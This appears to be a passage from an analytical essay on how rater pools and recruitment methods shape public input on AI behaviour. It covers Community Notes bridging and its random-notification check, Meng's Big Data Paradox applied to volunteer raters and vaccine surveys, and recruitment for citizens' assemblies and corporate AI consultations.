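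X rarely publishes notes that divide people along the second line. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split raters politically, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the furthest notes may simply be worse. Adding a second line to the model wouldn't get them published, since their intercepts would stay low, and requiring agreement on both lines would be even stricter. But with only one line, X can't distinguish a note that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the pool values and the other half rejects. X also loses the protection in the table's middle column, so the share of volunteers who trust institutions can affect which notes pass.

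An organizer who used bridging for a consultation on AI behavior would face this problem from the start. The main divide might be between people who trust AI companies and people who don't, between religious and secular people, or between people who use chatbots every day and people who never do. A model that places participants on one line would capture the strongest of these divides among them, and how well the two sides of the other divides were represented would depend on who happened to be recruited. More lines would help only with divides that have people on both sides in the pool.

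Adding more lines cannot recover the views of people who never take part, as small language communities show most plainly. *Two Fault Lines* found only 1,921 notes in Greek script among 2.3 million. They had a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. When the researchers reweighted the Greek notes to match the overall spread of ratings per note, the rate rose to 11.7%. Greek notes therefore seem to be held back mostly by a lack of raters rather than by the rule. The adjustment may overstate the effect of having few raters, because publication also attracts ratings, but the same method left only Hindi below the overall rate among the ten language groups studied.

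X could publish more of these notes by lowering the publication threshold for small languages. *Two Fault Lines* advises against this because coordinated groups are easiest to assemble in small, close-knit communities. It recommends recruiting more raters in those languages instead.

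## What random sampling corrects, and the random check Community Notes added

More raters would let X decide more notes in small languages. But a bigger pool of volunteers does not necessarily give a more accurate picture of what X's users think, because new volunteers may differ from other users in the same ways as the old ones. A random sample of a few hundred users can give a more accurate picture than a million volunteers.

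### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the error in a sample's average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is zero if everyone agrees and 0.5 if people are evenly split. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's opinion and whether they take part. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to take part.

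Suppose X had only 1,000 users, and 500 of them would find a note helpful. If 60 of these supporters and 40 opponents rate it, approval among the raters is 60%, ten percentage points too high. Since a tenth of the users took part, the middle factor is √(0.9 / 0.1), or 3. The correlation is about 0.067, and 0.067 × 3 × 0.5 gives the error of 0.10.

The identity is exact however people came to take part, but it assumes that they report their real opinions. If raters conform to the expected verdict, that adds a separate error.

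A simple random sample of m people from a large population has an average squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error shows how large a random sample would be equally accurate:

σ² / m = ρ² × (1 − f) / f × σ²

m = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

This m is the effective sample size. In the example it is 25, so the 100 volunteers are only as informative as 25 users chosen at random.

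### What 1.3 million raters are worth

About 1.3 million people had rated a note by December 2025. X had 520 million monthly users that month, according to company figures reported by Social Media Today, so f was 0.25%.

For ρ, Meng provides a value from a real survey. In a large study of the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and being recorded in the data was about −0.005. Only the size matters here, because the formula squares it:

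m = 0.0025 / 0.9975 × 1 / 0.005² ≈ 100

If the same correlation held for Community Notes, its 1.3 million raters would reveal the average opinion of X's users about as accurately as 100 users picked at random. The equivalent is 103 randomly picked users with newer figures, which are the about 1.41 million people who had taken part by June 2026 and the 550 million monthly users X reported in March.

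The user count probably overstates how many people use X. SpaceX, which now owns X, counts users of X and the chatbot Grok together. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* (2026) also quotes the company's admission that its account totals may include active bots. But even if X had only 300 million human users, the pool of 1.3 million would still be only as accurate as a random sample of about 175.

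A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible. When opinion is evenly split, it means that 275 of every 100,000 supporters take part, compared with 225 of every 100,000 opponents. Because so few people take part at all, that small difference in absolute terms makes supporters 22% more likely to be in the pool. The table shows other values, with f at 0.25% and true approval at 50%:

| ρ | How much likelier supporters are to take part | Approval in the pool | Equivalent random sample |
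|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.04 times | 51% | 2,500 |
| 0.005 | 1.22 times | 55% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 times | 60% | 25 |
| 0.02 | 2.3 times | 70% | 6 |

Nobody knows which row describes Community Notes. The correlation depends on the question, so it could be close to zero for notes about scams and much larger for notes about vaccines. As Meng explains, it can't be estimated from the ratings alone, because they come only from people who took part. An outsider would also need to know what the people who never rated think.

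Ignoring this problem makes the results look far more certain than they are. If ρ is 0.005, someone who treated the 1.3 million raters as a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point for an estimate that was five points off. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

A random draw solves the problem by making ρ tiny. Chance still produces some correlation in any one draw, but its typical size is 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 520 million users, that is about 0.00004, less than a hundredth of the value in the example.

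Recruiting more volunteers helps much less. If the pool doubled and ρ stayed at 0.005, its effective size would double to 200. But if the new volunteers split 55 to 45 like the old ones, the pool would still be five points off and worth a sample of 100. (In Meng's formula, ρ would have risen to 0.007.) The statistics blog discussion *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a sample of 99% of the population would have almost no error even if it were somewhat biased. A much smaller share offers little protection against bias. In one of Meng's examples, data from half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, are worth a random sample of at most 400 when ρ is 0.05.

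### From the pool to a single note

Individual notes get far fewer ratings than these figures suggest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report 135 million ratings on 1.9 million notes for March 2025, an average of about 71 per note, and half of all notes get fewer than 40. With so few ratings, chance adds to the error from self-selection.

Suppose a note gets 37 ratings, drawn at random from a pool in which 60% approve of the note, while only half of all X users would. If the ratings are used to estimate approval among all users, the ten-point bias adds 0.0100 to the average squared error and chance adds 0.0065, so the 37 ratings are about as accurate as 15 from randomly chosen X users. No number of ratings from this pool can be more accurate than 25 from randomly chosen users.

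But Community Notes doesn't publish notes by simple approval, so these percentages aren't error rates for its verdicts. Bridging removes the part of the selection bias that lies along the main line of disagreement. Other bias remains, such as any that arises if volunteers are stricter about small errors than other users are.

### The vaccine surveys

It is rare to have an official count against which to check a huge survey. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, used one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which recorded how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. They compared it with three online surveys:

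| Survey | Typical size | How it recruited people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in the Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to randomly selected households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Online panel recruited by mail from randomly selected addresses | 4.2 points |

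The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the two big surveys almost always missed it. In April 2021, the Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million answers a week, but its effective sample size was below 10.

The official count also had errors, because states reported some doses late. Bradley and colleagues tested how much this mattered by allowing for errors of up to 10% in the count, which is too little to explain a gap of 17 points. Both big surveys had been only a few points off in January, so they also overstated how much uptake had risen, although tracking change was one of the Facebook survey's stated aims.

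Education is part of the explanation. The share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points lower in the Facebook sample than in the adult population, even after the survey's weighting, which did not account for education. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In the Census survey, 39% of people with no more than a high school education had received a dose, compared with 67% of those with a postgraduate degree.

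But the Census Bureau did adjust for education and race, and its survey still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points. Presumably the people who answered were more likely to be vaccinated than others with the same education and race. An organizer who balances a group of volunteers by age, sex and education could have the same problem and see no sign of it in the group's makeup.

All three surveys chose whom to invite at random, but that was not enough by itself. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* reports that Facebook invited a random sample of its users each day, and about 40,000 people a day took part. Users who scrolled past the invitation were not in the data. The Census Bureau could contact only the 81% or so of households for which it had a phone number or email address. Ipsos, by contrast, wrote to people at their home addresses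 and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none.

The same pattern appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the Facebook-based survey there, with a median of 25,000 responses, had an average error of 37% in its estimates of vaccine uptake, while a survey a tenth of that size had an average error of 14%.

The answers to these surveys could be checked against an official figure. An organizer who asks how blunt a chatbot should be with a frightened patient has no such figure, so an error of 17 points could go unnoticed.

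### How the random check works

X has added a form of random sampling to Community Notes, which it presented as a new way to resist manipulation. It compares a note's usual score with the score from contributors who rated the note because a randomized notification asked them to:

1. X sends notifications to randomly selected contributors, asking them to rate the note.
2. It keeps the resulting ratings from contributors who also qualify for ordinary scoring. The check needs at least eight such ratings, including two from each side of the main line of disagreement.
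3. It calculates a second note intercept from these ratings alone.
4. If the note is due to become Helpful, X holds it back when the second intercept is at most 0.30 and is also more than 0.15 below the ordinary one.

Three invented notes show how the two conditions work together. The intercepts are simplified as in the earlier examples, and both sides are equally represented and equally approving.

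| Invented note | All raters | Ordinary intercept | Randomly notified raters | Second intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 28 of 40 Helpful | 0.43 | 6 of 10 Helpful | 0.35 | Shown |
| D | 36 of 40 Helpful | 0.61 | 4 of 8 Helpful | 0.26 | Held back |
| E | 34 of 50 Helpful | 0.42 | 14 of 26 Helpful | 0.29 | Shown |

Note C passes because its second intercept is above 0.30. Note D fails on both conditions. Its ratings could come from a campaign whose members all rated it Helpful, while other contributors were evenly divided. Note E's second intercept is low enough to fail, but X shows the note because that intercept is only about 0.12 below the ordinary one.

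The second condition rarely makes a difference. If a note's ordinary intercept is above 0.45, any second intercept of 0.30 or less is more than 0.15 lower, so the condition saves only notes that barely cleared the 0.40 threshold.

X does not require the second intercept to reach 0.40, which makes sense because eight ratings are a very small sample. The next table shows how often X would hold back different notes, if the notified raters are split evenly between the two sides:

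| Notified contributors who would approve | Ordinary intercept | Held back with 8 ratings | Held back with 24 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.52 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 0.43 | 19% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.61, raised by a campaign | 64% | 73% |
| 40% | 0.61, raised by a campaign | 83% | 95% |

With eight ratings, the check would stop nearly a fifth of the notes that 70% of contributors honestly approve of. Tripling the number of ratings would prevent most of those mistakes and catch more of the manipulated notes. A note that X holds back by mistake should get another chance if more notified contributors rate it, since the program keeps recalculating scores.

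The check probably dates from 2025. X's list of announcements places it just before an experimental scoring method called the Gaussian Model. A submission by the research organization ISD in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) mentions a new scoring pilot announced in November 2025. If that was the Gaussian Model, the random check had started by then. X does not seem to have published how many notes it has held back. Outsiders might be able to work out the number from the code and ratings that X publishes, but they would need to know which ratings came from the notifications.

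### What the random draw leaves out

The random check is well designed to resist coordinated groups. Suppose 1,000 contributors agree to approve a misleading note. In ordinary scoring, they could all rate it on the same afternoon and easily outnumber everyone else. But if X notifies a random 500 of the roughly 605,000 people who rate in a month, it will on average reach fewer than one member of the group. Members cannot raise their chances of being picked by being more active or more interested in the post.

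The draw also reduces the influence of the busiest contributors. The top 1% of raters supply almost a quarter of all ratings, but if every rater had an equal chance of being drawn, they would get only 1% of the notifications. If they answered half of theirs and everyone else answered one in 20, they would supply about 9% of the answers.

That example also shows a weakness, because contributors can ignore the request. According to X's documentation page *Needs Your Help ranking*, the alerts go to a random selection of contributors, but each person's settings limit how many they receive. Someone who finds the alerts annoying and chooses to receive fewer has a smaller chance of being asked. Similarly, the Facebook survey showed its invitation to people chosen at random, but whether they answered depended on their interest.

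X also chooses which notes to send out. According to the same page, it uses the criteria for the Needs Your Help tab, which favor popular posts and notes that early raters liked. This is a reasonable use of volunteers' attention, since a bad note does more harm on a popular post. But if the check relies on these alerts, a note on an obscure post may never collect eight answers, and X would then show it based on its ordinary score alone.

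The more basic limitation is that X draws its random sample only from enrolled contributors, who are about a quarter of one percent of its users. The check can show that the people who happened to rate a note differ from contributors in general, but not that contributors differ from everyone else. If joining Community Notes appeals mainly to people who trust newspapers, the randomly notified raters will mostly trust newspapers too.

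The random check also leaves out some contributors, because Community Notes drops the ratings of people below its pass mark. Random notifications could reach the 25 people in the earlier example who thought small factual slips did not deserve a note, but their ratings would not count. The check would therefore show the same unanimous approval as the ordinary score.

Finally, the check can only stop notes from being shown. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. One of these posts had 4.6 million views. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that people and AI programs proposed more than 50 notes correcting the claim, and none was shown, even though there were enough ratings. Even if randomly notified contributors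 from both sides had approved one of those notes, the check would not have published it. The check also doesn't protect against campaigns to keep accurate notes hidden.

X could add a matching rule that published a note when randomly notified raters approved of it strongly enough, but the rule would need more than eight ratings. With eight, a note that only half of contributors approve of would reach 0.40 by chance about 14% of the time, and with 24 it would still do so about 8% of the time. Since most proposed notes never become Helpful, even a small error rate could let through many weak ones. The program's designers have always been more willing to miss good notes than to show bad ones, so it makes sense that they used random sampling only as a veto.

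### Surveys of ordinary users

X also surveys users in the United States to measure the quality of notes. As the random-sample surveys in the 2022 Birdwatch paper show, this can add the judgments of people who have not enrolled in anything or chosen which notes to judge, and who earn no points for agreeing with other raters.

Such surveys therefore avoid several of the problems with contributors' ratings. Their results still depend on who agrees to answer, and a US sample is of little use for assessing notes in Japanese or Greek. Respondents may also rate an inaccurate note as helpful, so their ratings do not measure accuracy.

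X uses the surveys to judge how well the program works on average, not to decide whether a particular note should appear. X could also use them to estimate ρ, the number missing from Meng's formula, by asking a random sample of users to rate the same notes as contributors and measuring the gap between the two groups. A gap of five percentage points on an evenly divided question, for example, would put ρ at about 0.005.

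Surveying users about every published note may be practical. Nudo and colleagues counted 152,565 Helpful notes up to December 2025, or roughly 130 a day since the public launch. Getting answers from 100 users about each note would take 13,000 responses a day, a third of what the Facebook vaccine survey collected a day in the United States alone. For the results to be more reliable than that survey's, X would have to get answers from users who normally ignore survey requests.

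## How public consultations on AI behavior have recruited participants

X randomly notifies raters from among people who have already enrolled in Community Notes. Sortition starts from a list of residents, most of whom have never volunteered for anything similar. Since nearly everyone invited declines, an outsider judging a panel needs to know how many people were invited, how many volunteered and how many were selected.

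### From 7,000 addresses to 40 seats

In November 2025, EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for the country's French-speaking region. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the numbers for each stage:

1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by sex and by age group from 16 up.
2. EPFL sent letters asking people to fill in a short online questionnaire about AI, and 734 did so (about 10%).
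3. The questionnaire also asked whether they would attend an assembly for four full days. There were 177 people willing and available, or 2.5% of everyone invited.
4. The organizers set targets for age, sex, education and political leaning. They gave each volunteer a selection probability adjusted to meet the targets, then drew names at random.
5. When someone declined, they drew a replacement in the same way until they had 40 members.

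Volunteers had answered the same questionnaire as everyone else, so EPFL could measure how the group changed from stage to stage:

| Share of each group | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

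Graduates were more willing than other respondents to give up four days, and people on the right were less willing. The draw more than reversed the difference in education. It only partly closed the political gap, but the 8.1% is three of the 37 members who answered that question, so one more right-wing member would have brought the share close to that among respondents.

EPFL compared these groups with each other but not with the region's population. Jura has about 3% of the region's residents but got 8 of the 40 seats, while Vaud has nearly 40% of the residents but supplied 17.3% of the survey respondents. The most likely reason is that the addresses were spread evenly over the seven cantons, at about 1,000 each, which would have made a resident of Jura more than ten times as likely to get a letter as a resident of Vaud. That is a reasonable way to include small cantons, but the survey's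 percentages would need weighting to describe the whole region, and EPFL's note on its method describes no weighting.

More importantly, the questionnaire could also show whether people who volunteer for an AI assembly think differently about AI from people who only fill in a survey, since all 734 respondents rated the same risks and benefits. EPFL's comparison of the three groups covers their backgrounds and political leanings but not these ratings.

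The 40 members wrote the proposals themselves. They agreed on 20, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. EPFL could publish these proposals and pass them on, but as a university it had no power to adopt them.

### Drawing a balanced panel

The final draw has to meet every quota at once, and some ways of doing this leave certain volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXIMIN, an algorithm that meets the quotas while keeping the volunteers' chances as equal as possible.

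Some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection is unavoidable when the quotas don't match the volunteer pool. If eight of ten volunteers have degrees and two of the four panel seats are reserved for people without one, both non-graduates are certain of a seat while each graduate has a 25% chance. But when there are several quotas, a poor selection method can add inequality that the quotas don't require.

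Suppose 17 people, five of them non-graduates, volunteer for a panel with two seats. The panel must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one of them must be under 45 and the other older. This allows either a younger graduate with an older non-graduate or an older graduate with a younger non-graduate. A simple method fills one seat at a time, starting with the scarcer group. It picks a non-graduate at random, then a graduate from the other age group.

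| Invented volunteers | Number | Each person's chance, one seat at a time | Each person's chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 8 | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Older graduates | 4 | 20% | 8.3% |
| Young non-graduates | 4 | 20% | 8.3% |
| Older non-graduate | 1 | 20% | 67% |

The eight young graduates can be selected only alongside the one older non-graduate, whom the simple method picks one time in five. LEXIMIN picks her two times in three. This raises the lowest chance of selection for anyone in the pool to 8.3%, the highest possible under any lottery that meets the quotas, but it also makes her much more likely to serve than anyone else.

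Real pools allow too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few that meet the quotas and finds the lottery among them that gives the volunteer least likely to be selected the best chance. It then searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates, stopping when no such panel exists. If several lotteries share the same lowest chance, it chooses the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel from the resulting lottery.

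Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, a widely used older algorithm that fills seats one at a time, on data from ten real assemblies. In eight of the ten, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of being selected of about 0.3% or less. The largest assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so equal chances would have given each volunteer 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. The volunteers with very low chances under LEGACY had several traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers, like the young graduates in the example.

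The method also lets volunteers check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers turned LEXIMIN's lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and picked one live, using lottery machines to draw its three digits. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of being selected was 4.7%.

LEXIMIN is fair only to people who volunteer, and Flanigan and colleagues put typical response rates at 2% to 5%. A panel can also be unrepresentative on traits the organizer doesn't measure. Suppose a third of the people in every age and education group are enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are twice as likely to volunteer. Half of the volunteers in each group will then be enthusiasts, and so will half of the panel on average, even if the panel matches the population exactly on age and education. An organizer could add a quota for attitudes to AI, but would first need to know how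 common each attitude is in the population.

### Quota samples from paid panels

An organizer recruits a quota sample through a company that keeps a list of people who answer surveys for money, rather than by letter. The organizer orders, for example, 1,000 US adults, and the places within each quota usually go to whoever responds first.

A sample recruited from a survey company's list of members can match the census as closely as a citizens' assembly does, and recruiting it takes days instead of months. Reaching people in many countries is also cheap. But people who never joined the list have no chance of being picked, and members who check for surveys every morning have a better chance than those who look once a month.

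Sortition and quota sampling both end up with volunteers and balance them. But sortition begins with a list that covers nearly everyone, so the organizer can count the people who don't volunteer. Of the people EPFL invited, 97.5% did not offer to attend. A quota sample is drawn from the company's list, and there is no comparable figure for people who were never on that list.

### Two assemblies in 2026

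In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met in an assembly over three weekends to advise the county on its use of AI. The county council had backed the assembly after reporters found that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) covers the assembly from the first weekend to the vote.

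The organizer, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 letters to randomly selected addresses. It then used a tool called Panel to draw a representative group from the people who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Neither account gives the number of replies, but at the typical response rate of 2% to 5%, there would have been 300 to 750.

Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, told the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie that the addresses came from the voter file and tax records. A tenant who isn't registered to vote could be missing from both. Her team also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organizations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Delivering these by hand was sensible, but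 it means some residents' chances of being invited are unknown.

Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours of work, or $12.50 an hour. That would help some people attend but wouldn't replace many wages. One member told KNKX that she took part because she was "very against AI", while another was a software engineer who used it every day. The organizers could balance the group by age or neighborhood, but people with strong views for or against AI still had more reason to reply.

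Even the size of the assembly is unclear. The National Civic League and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40 members, but KNKX counted 29. The votes fit the smaller number better. One recommendation got 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40 (31 would be 78% and 32 would be 80%). The organizers may have planned for 40 and filled fewer seats, or some members may have left along the way. If members left, there was another round of self-selection after the balancing draw.

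The members wrote the recommendations, posted them on the walls for comments, and voted anonymously on their phones. Recommendations needed 80% of the votes to pass, and 35 did. The final report described several dozen others that received more than half of the votes as having "broad support".

The recommendation with 79% support was that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department. If 29 people voted, it failed by one vote. In a panel this small, chance in who is selected can easily decide a vote this close. If 75% of all residents would support a recommendation after the same deliberation, it would still pass in about 23% of randomly drawn panels of 29. With 85% support, it would fail in about 26% of them.

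The organizers also influenced what members could propose. Several members wanted to discuss the environmental impact of data centers, but the facilitators kept returning to matters the county controls. Those members wrote their own list in their free time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach it as an appendix. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members could not question the employees whose work they were writing rules for. Council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law, with a presentation scheduled for July 8.

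The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held a citizens' assembly from April to June 2026 on how digital technology and AI could help people live independently in old age. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*, the organizers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over, and 376 (7.5%) applied. The 78 members reflected the population in age, gender, origin, education and community size.

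The application rate was three times EPFL's, although members had to give up eight days instead of four. Some of the German meetings were online, which probably made it easier to take part. EPFL blamed its low response partly on short deadlines and a technical subject. Care in old age may also interest people who would ignore a letter about artificial intelligence.

The members recommended more robots in nursing homes and a chatbot, backed up by local staff, as the central contact point for questions about long-term care. The state parliament had commissioned the assembly and planned to debate the recommendations, then send them to a committee.

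### Open consultations and AI representatives

Other organizers still let anyone take part. France's national council on AI and digital technology (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique) ran an online consultation from December 10, 2025 to January 12, 2026 and received 6,122 responses. The council's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* acknowledges some "community bias" in the results, but the council adopted the respondents' priorities for its work program.

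A larger French consultation, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*, ended in October 2025 on the platform Make.org. It asked how AI could improve people's lives while limiting the risks, and participants could submit proposals and vote on other people's. There were 33,922 participants and 1,025 proposals, but only 102,236 votes, or about three per participant. The average participant voted on about one proposal in 340, so the results depend on which proposals each person saw as well as on who took part.

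Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI programs could attend consultations in people's place (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). They had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, people joined the discussion themselves. In the second, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

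Most people preferred to take part themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The budgets were part of an experiment, and no one adopted them. The experiment also didn't test deliberation among citizens, because even when people took part directly, the other four participants were AI agents playing invented people.

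In nearly 6,000 further discussions with simulated people, the researchers varied the instructions to each agent. Agents moved the final budget closer to what their person wanted when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or when they spoke later. If consultations start using such agents, participants could have very unequal influence even if the list of participants is perfectly balanced.

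### Deliberative polls for AI companies

Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a series of forums about its AI products. The forums use Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of people answers a survey, reads briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups, questions experts and then takes the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without the discussion. If opinions change more among participants than in the control group, the deliberation probably caused the difference.

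The lab has published accounts of several rounds, including the 2023 forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024), the 2024 forum (Stanford FSI, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*) and a round on AI glasses and other wearables (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an industry-wide forum that added Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The lab also ran a poll on government regulation of AI and described it in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

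| Held | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
| 2024 | AI agents | About 900 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | 202 nationally and 52 in Colorado | United States |
| November 2025 | AI agents (industry-wide) | 503 | India, United States |
| November 2025 | AI wearables | 319 | United States |

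The organizers describe the samples in Meta's forums and the industry-wide forum as representative. But neither Stanford's announcement of the industry-wide forum nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives a response rate or explains how the organizers found participants.

For the wearables forum, the lab published participants' sex, age, education and type of neighborhood. About 34% had at least a four-year degree, which is close to the US average. But some of the percentages can't come from simply counting the 319 participants. The youngest age group, for instance, is 7.1% of the total, which would be 22.6 people. The lab probably weighted the figures, in which case readers can learn little from them about how balanced the group was before weighting.

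Recruitment also affects comparisons over time. Before deliberating, 49.8% of the US participants in 2023 thought generative AI had a positive effect on their lives. In the 2025 wearables forum, 38.2% thought AI did. Americans may well have grown more skeptical, but a change in who was recruited could produce a similar fall.

In the wearables forum, the organizers supplied the proposals in advance, and the small groups wrote questions for the experts. The lab reported how support for the proposals changed, but no proposal passed or failed. For example, the share who wanted AI glasses to capture content only when the wearer directs them rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Much of the change came from participants forming an opinion, since the share with no opinion fell from 10.0% to 1.9%.

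In its account of the industry-wide forum, Meta says participants accepted AI agents for low-risk tasks but wanted safeguards, such as final approval, before trusting them with medical or financial ones. Meta names no product that changed as a result. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

Groups recruited in quite different ways gave similar answers on one question. In EPFL's survey, 90% wanted AI systems to always make clear when a person is talking to a machine. The Snohomish assembly recommended the same for the county's systems, and participants in the industry-wide forum also prioritized it. The wording differed, but groups recruited by almost any method would probably support a demand this popular. The method matters more for questions that divide people.

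### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, the company published results from a survey of about the same size. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants lived in 19 countries and had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and its other criteria biased the selection.

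Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because the best response was debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not vote on rules or read the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. If the company counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

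A researcher and an automated process both turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. They weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as whether a more permissive rule could allow large-scale political manipulation. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure that the new wording is what they wanted.

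This gave participants more direct influence over a widely used AI product than most other consultations have offered. But OpenAI chose the participants, the prompts and the candidate answers, and made the final decisions on the changes. The company has since listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

### The consultations before 2025

The best-known early example is Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, trains its models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write one. The sample was meant to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region.

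Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. This let them propose rules in their own words, which the people OpenAI surveyed could not do. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per participant.

Polis sorts participants into groups by their voting patterns, and the organizers favored statements that did well in every group. A statement's score is the groups' levels of agreement multiplied together, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 95% and 40% scores 0.38. Bridging in Community Notes has a similar aim, but here the votes came from a recruited sample, and participants did not have to qualify before their votes counted.

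*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles would govern the model even for users who disagree with them. Counting each group separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the score doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group in Polis.

Anthropic trained a test model on the public's constitution, and it performed about as well as one trained on the company's own. Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude but later added one principle from the public's version, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024.

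That same month, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited an assembly by sending about 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers. Around 450 people deliberated online in small groups. A text costs far less than a letter and reaches anyone with a phone, but the ministry had to send more than 400 for each participant. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the subject as the use of AI to improve the integrity of information, so the assembly was only partly about how AI itself should behave. Participants supported making online platforms verify who pays for advertisements, and Taiwan passed a law requiring this in July 2024.

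The Collective Intelligence Project later started the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round. Participants answer some questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. Members of the Swiss assembly, by contrast, did not want AI making decisions in their place. The questions and countries differed, but so did the recruitment, and people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than people who answer a letter.

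The project reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used the results, for example to decide what to evaluate. It planned to make the dialogues a permanent service in 2026.

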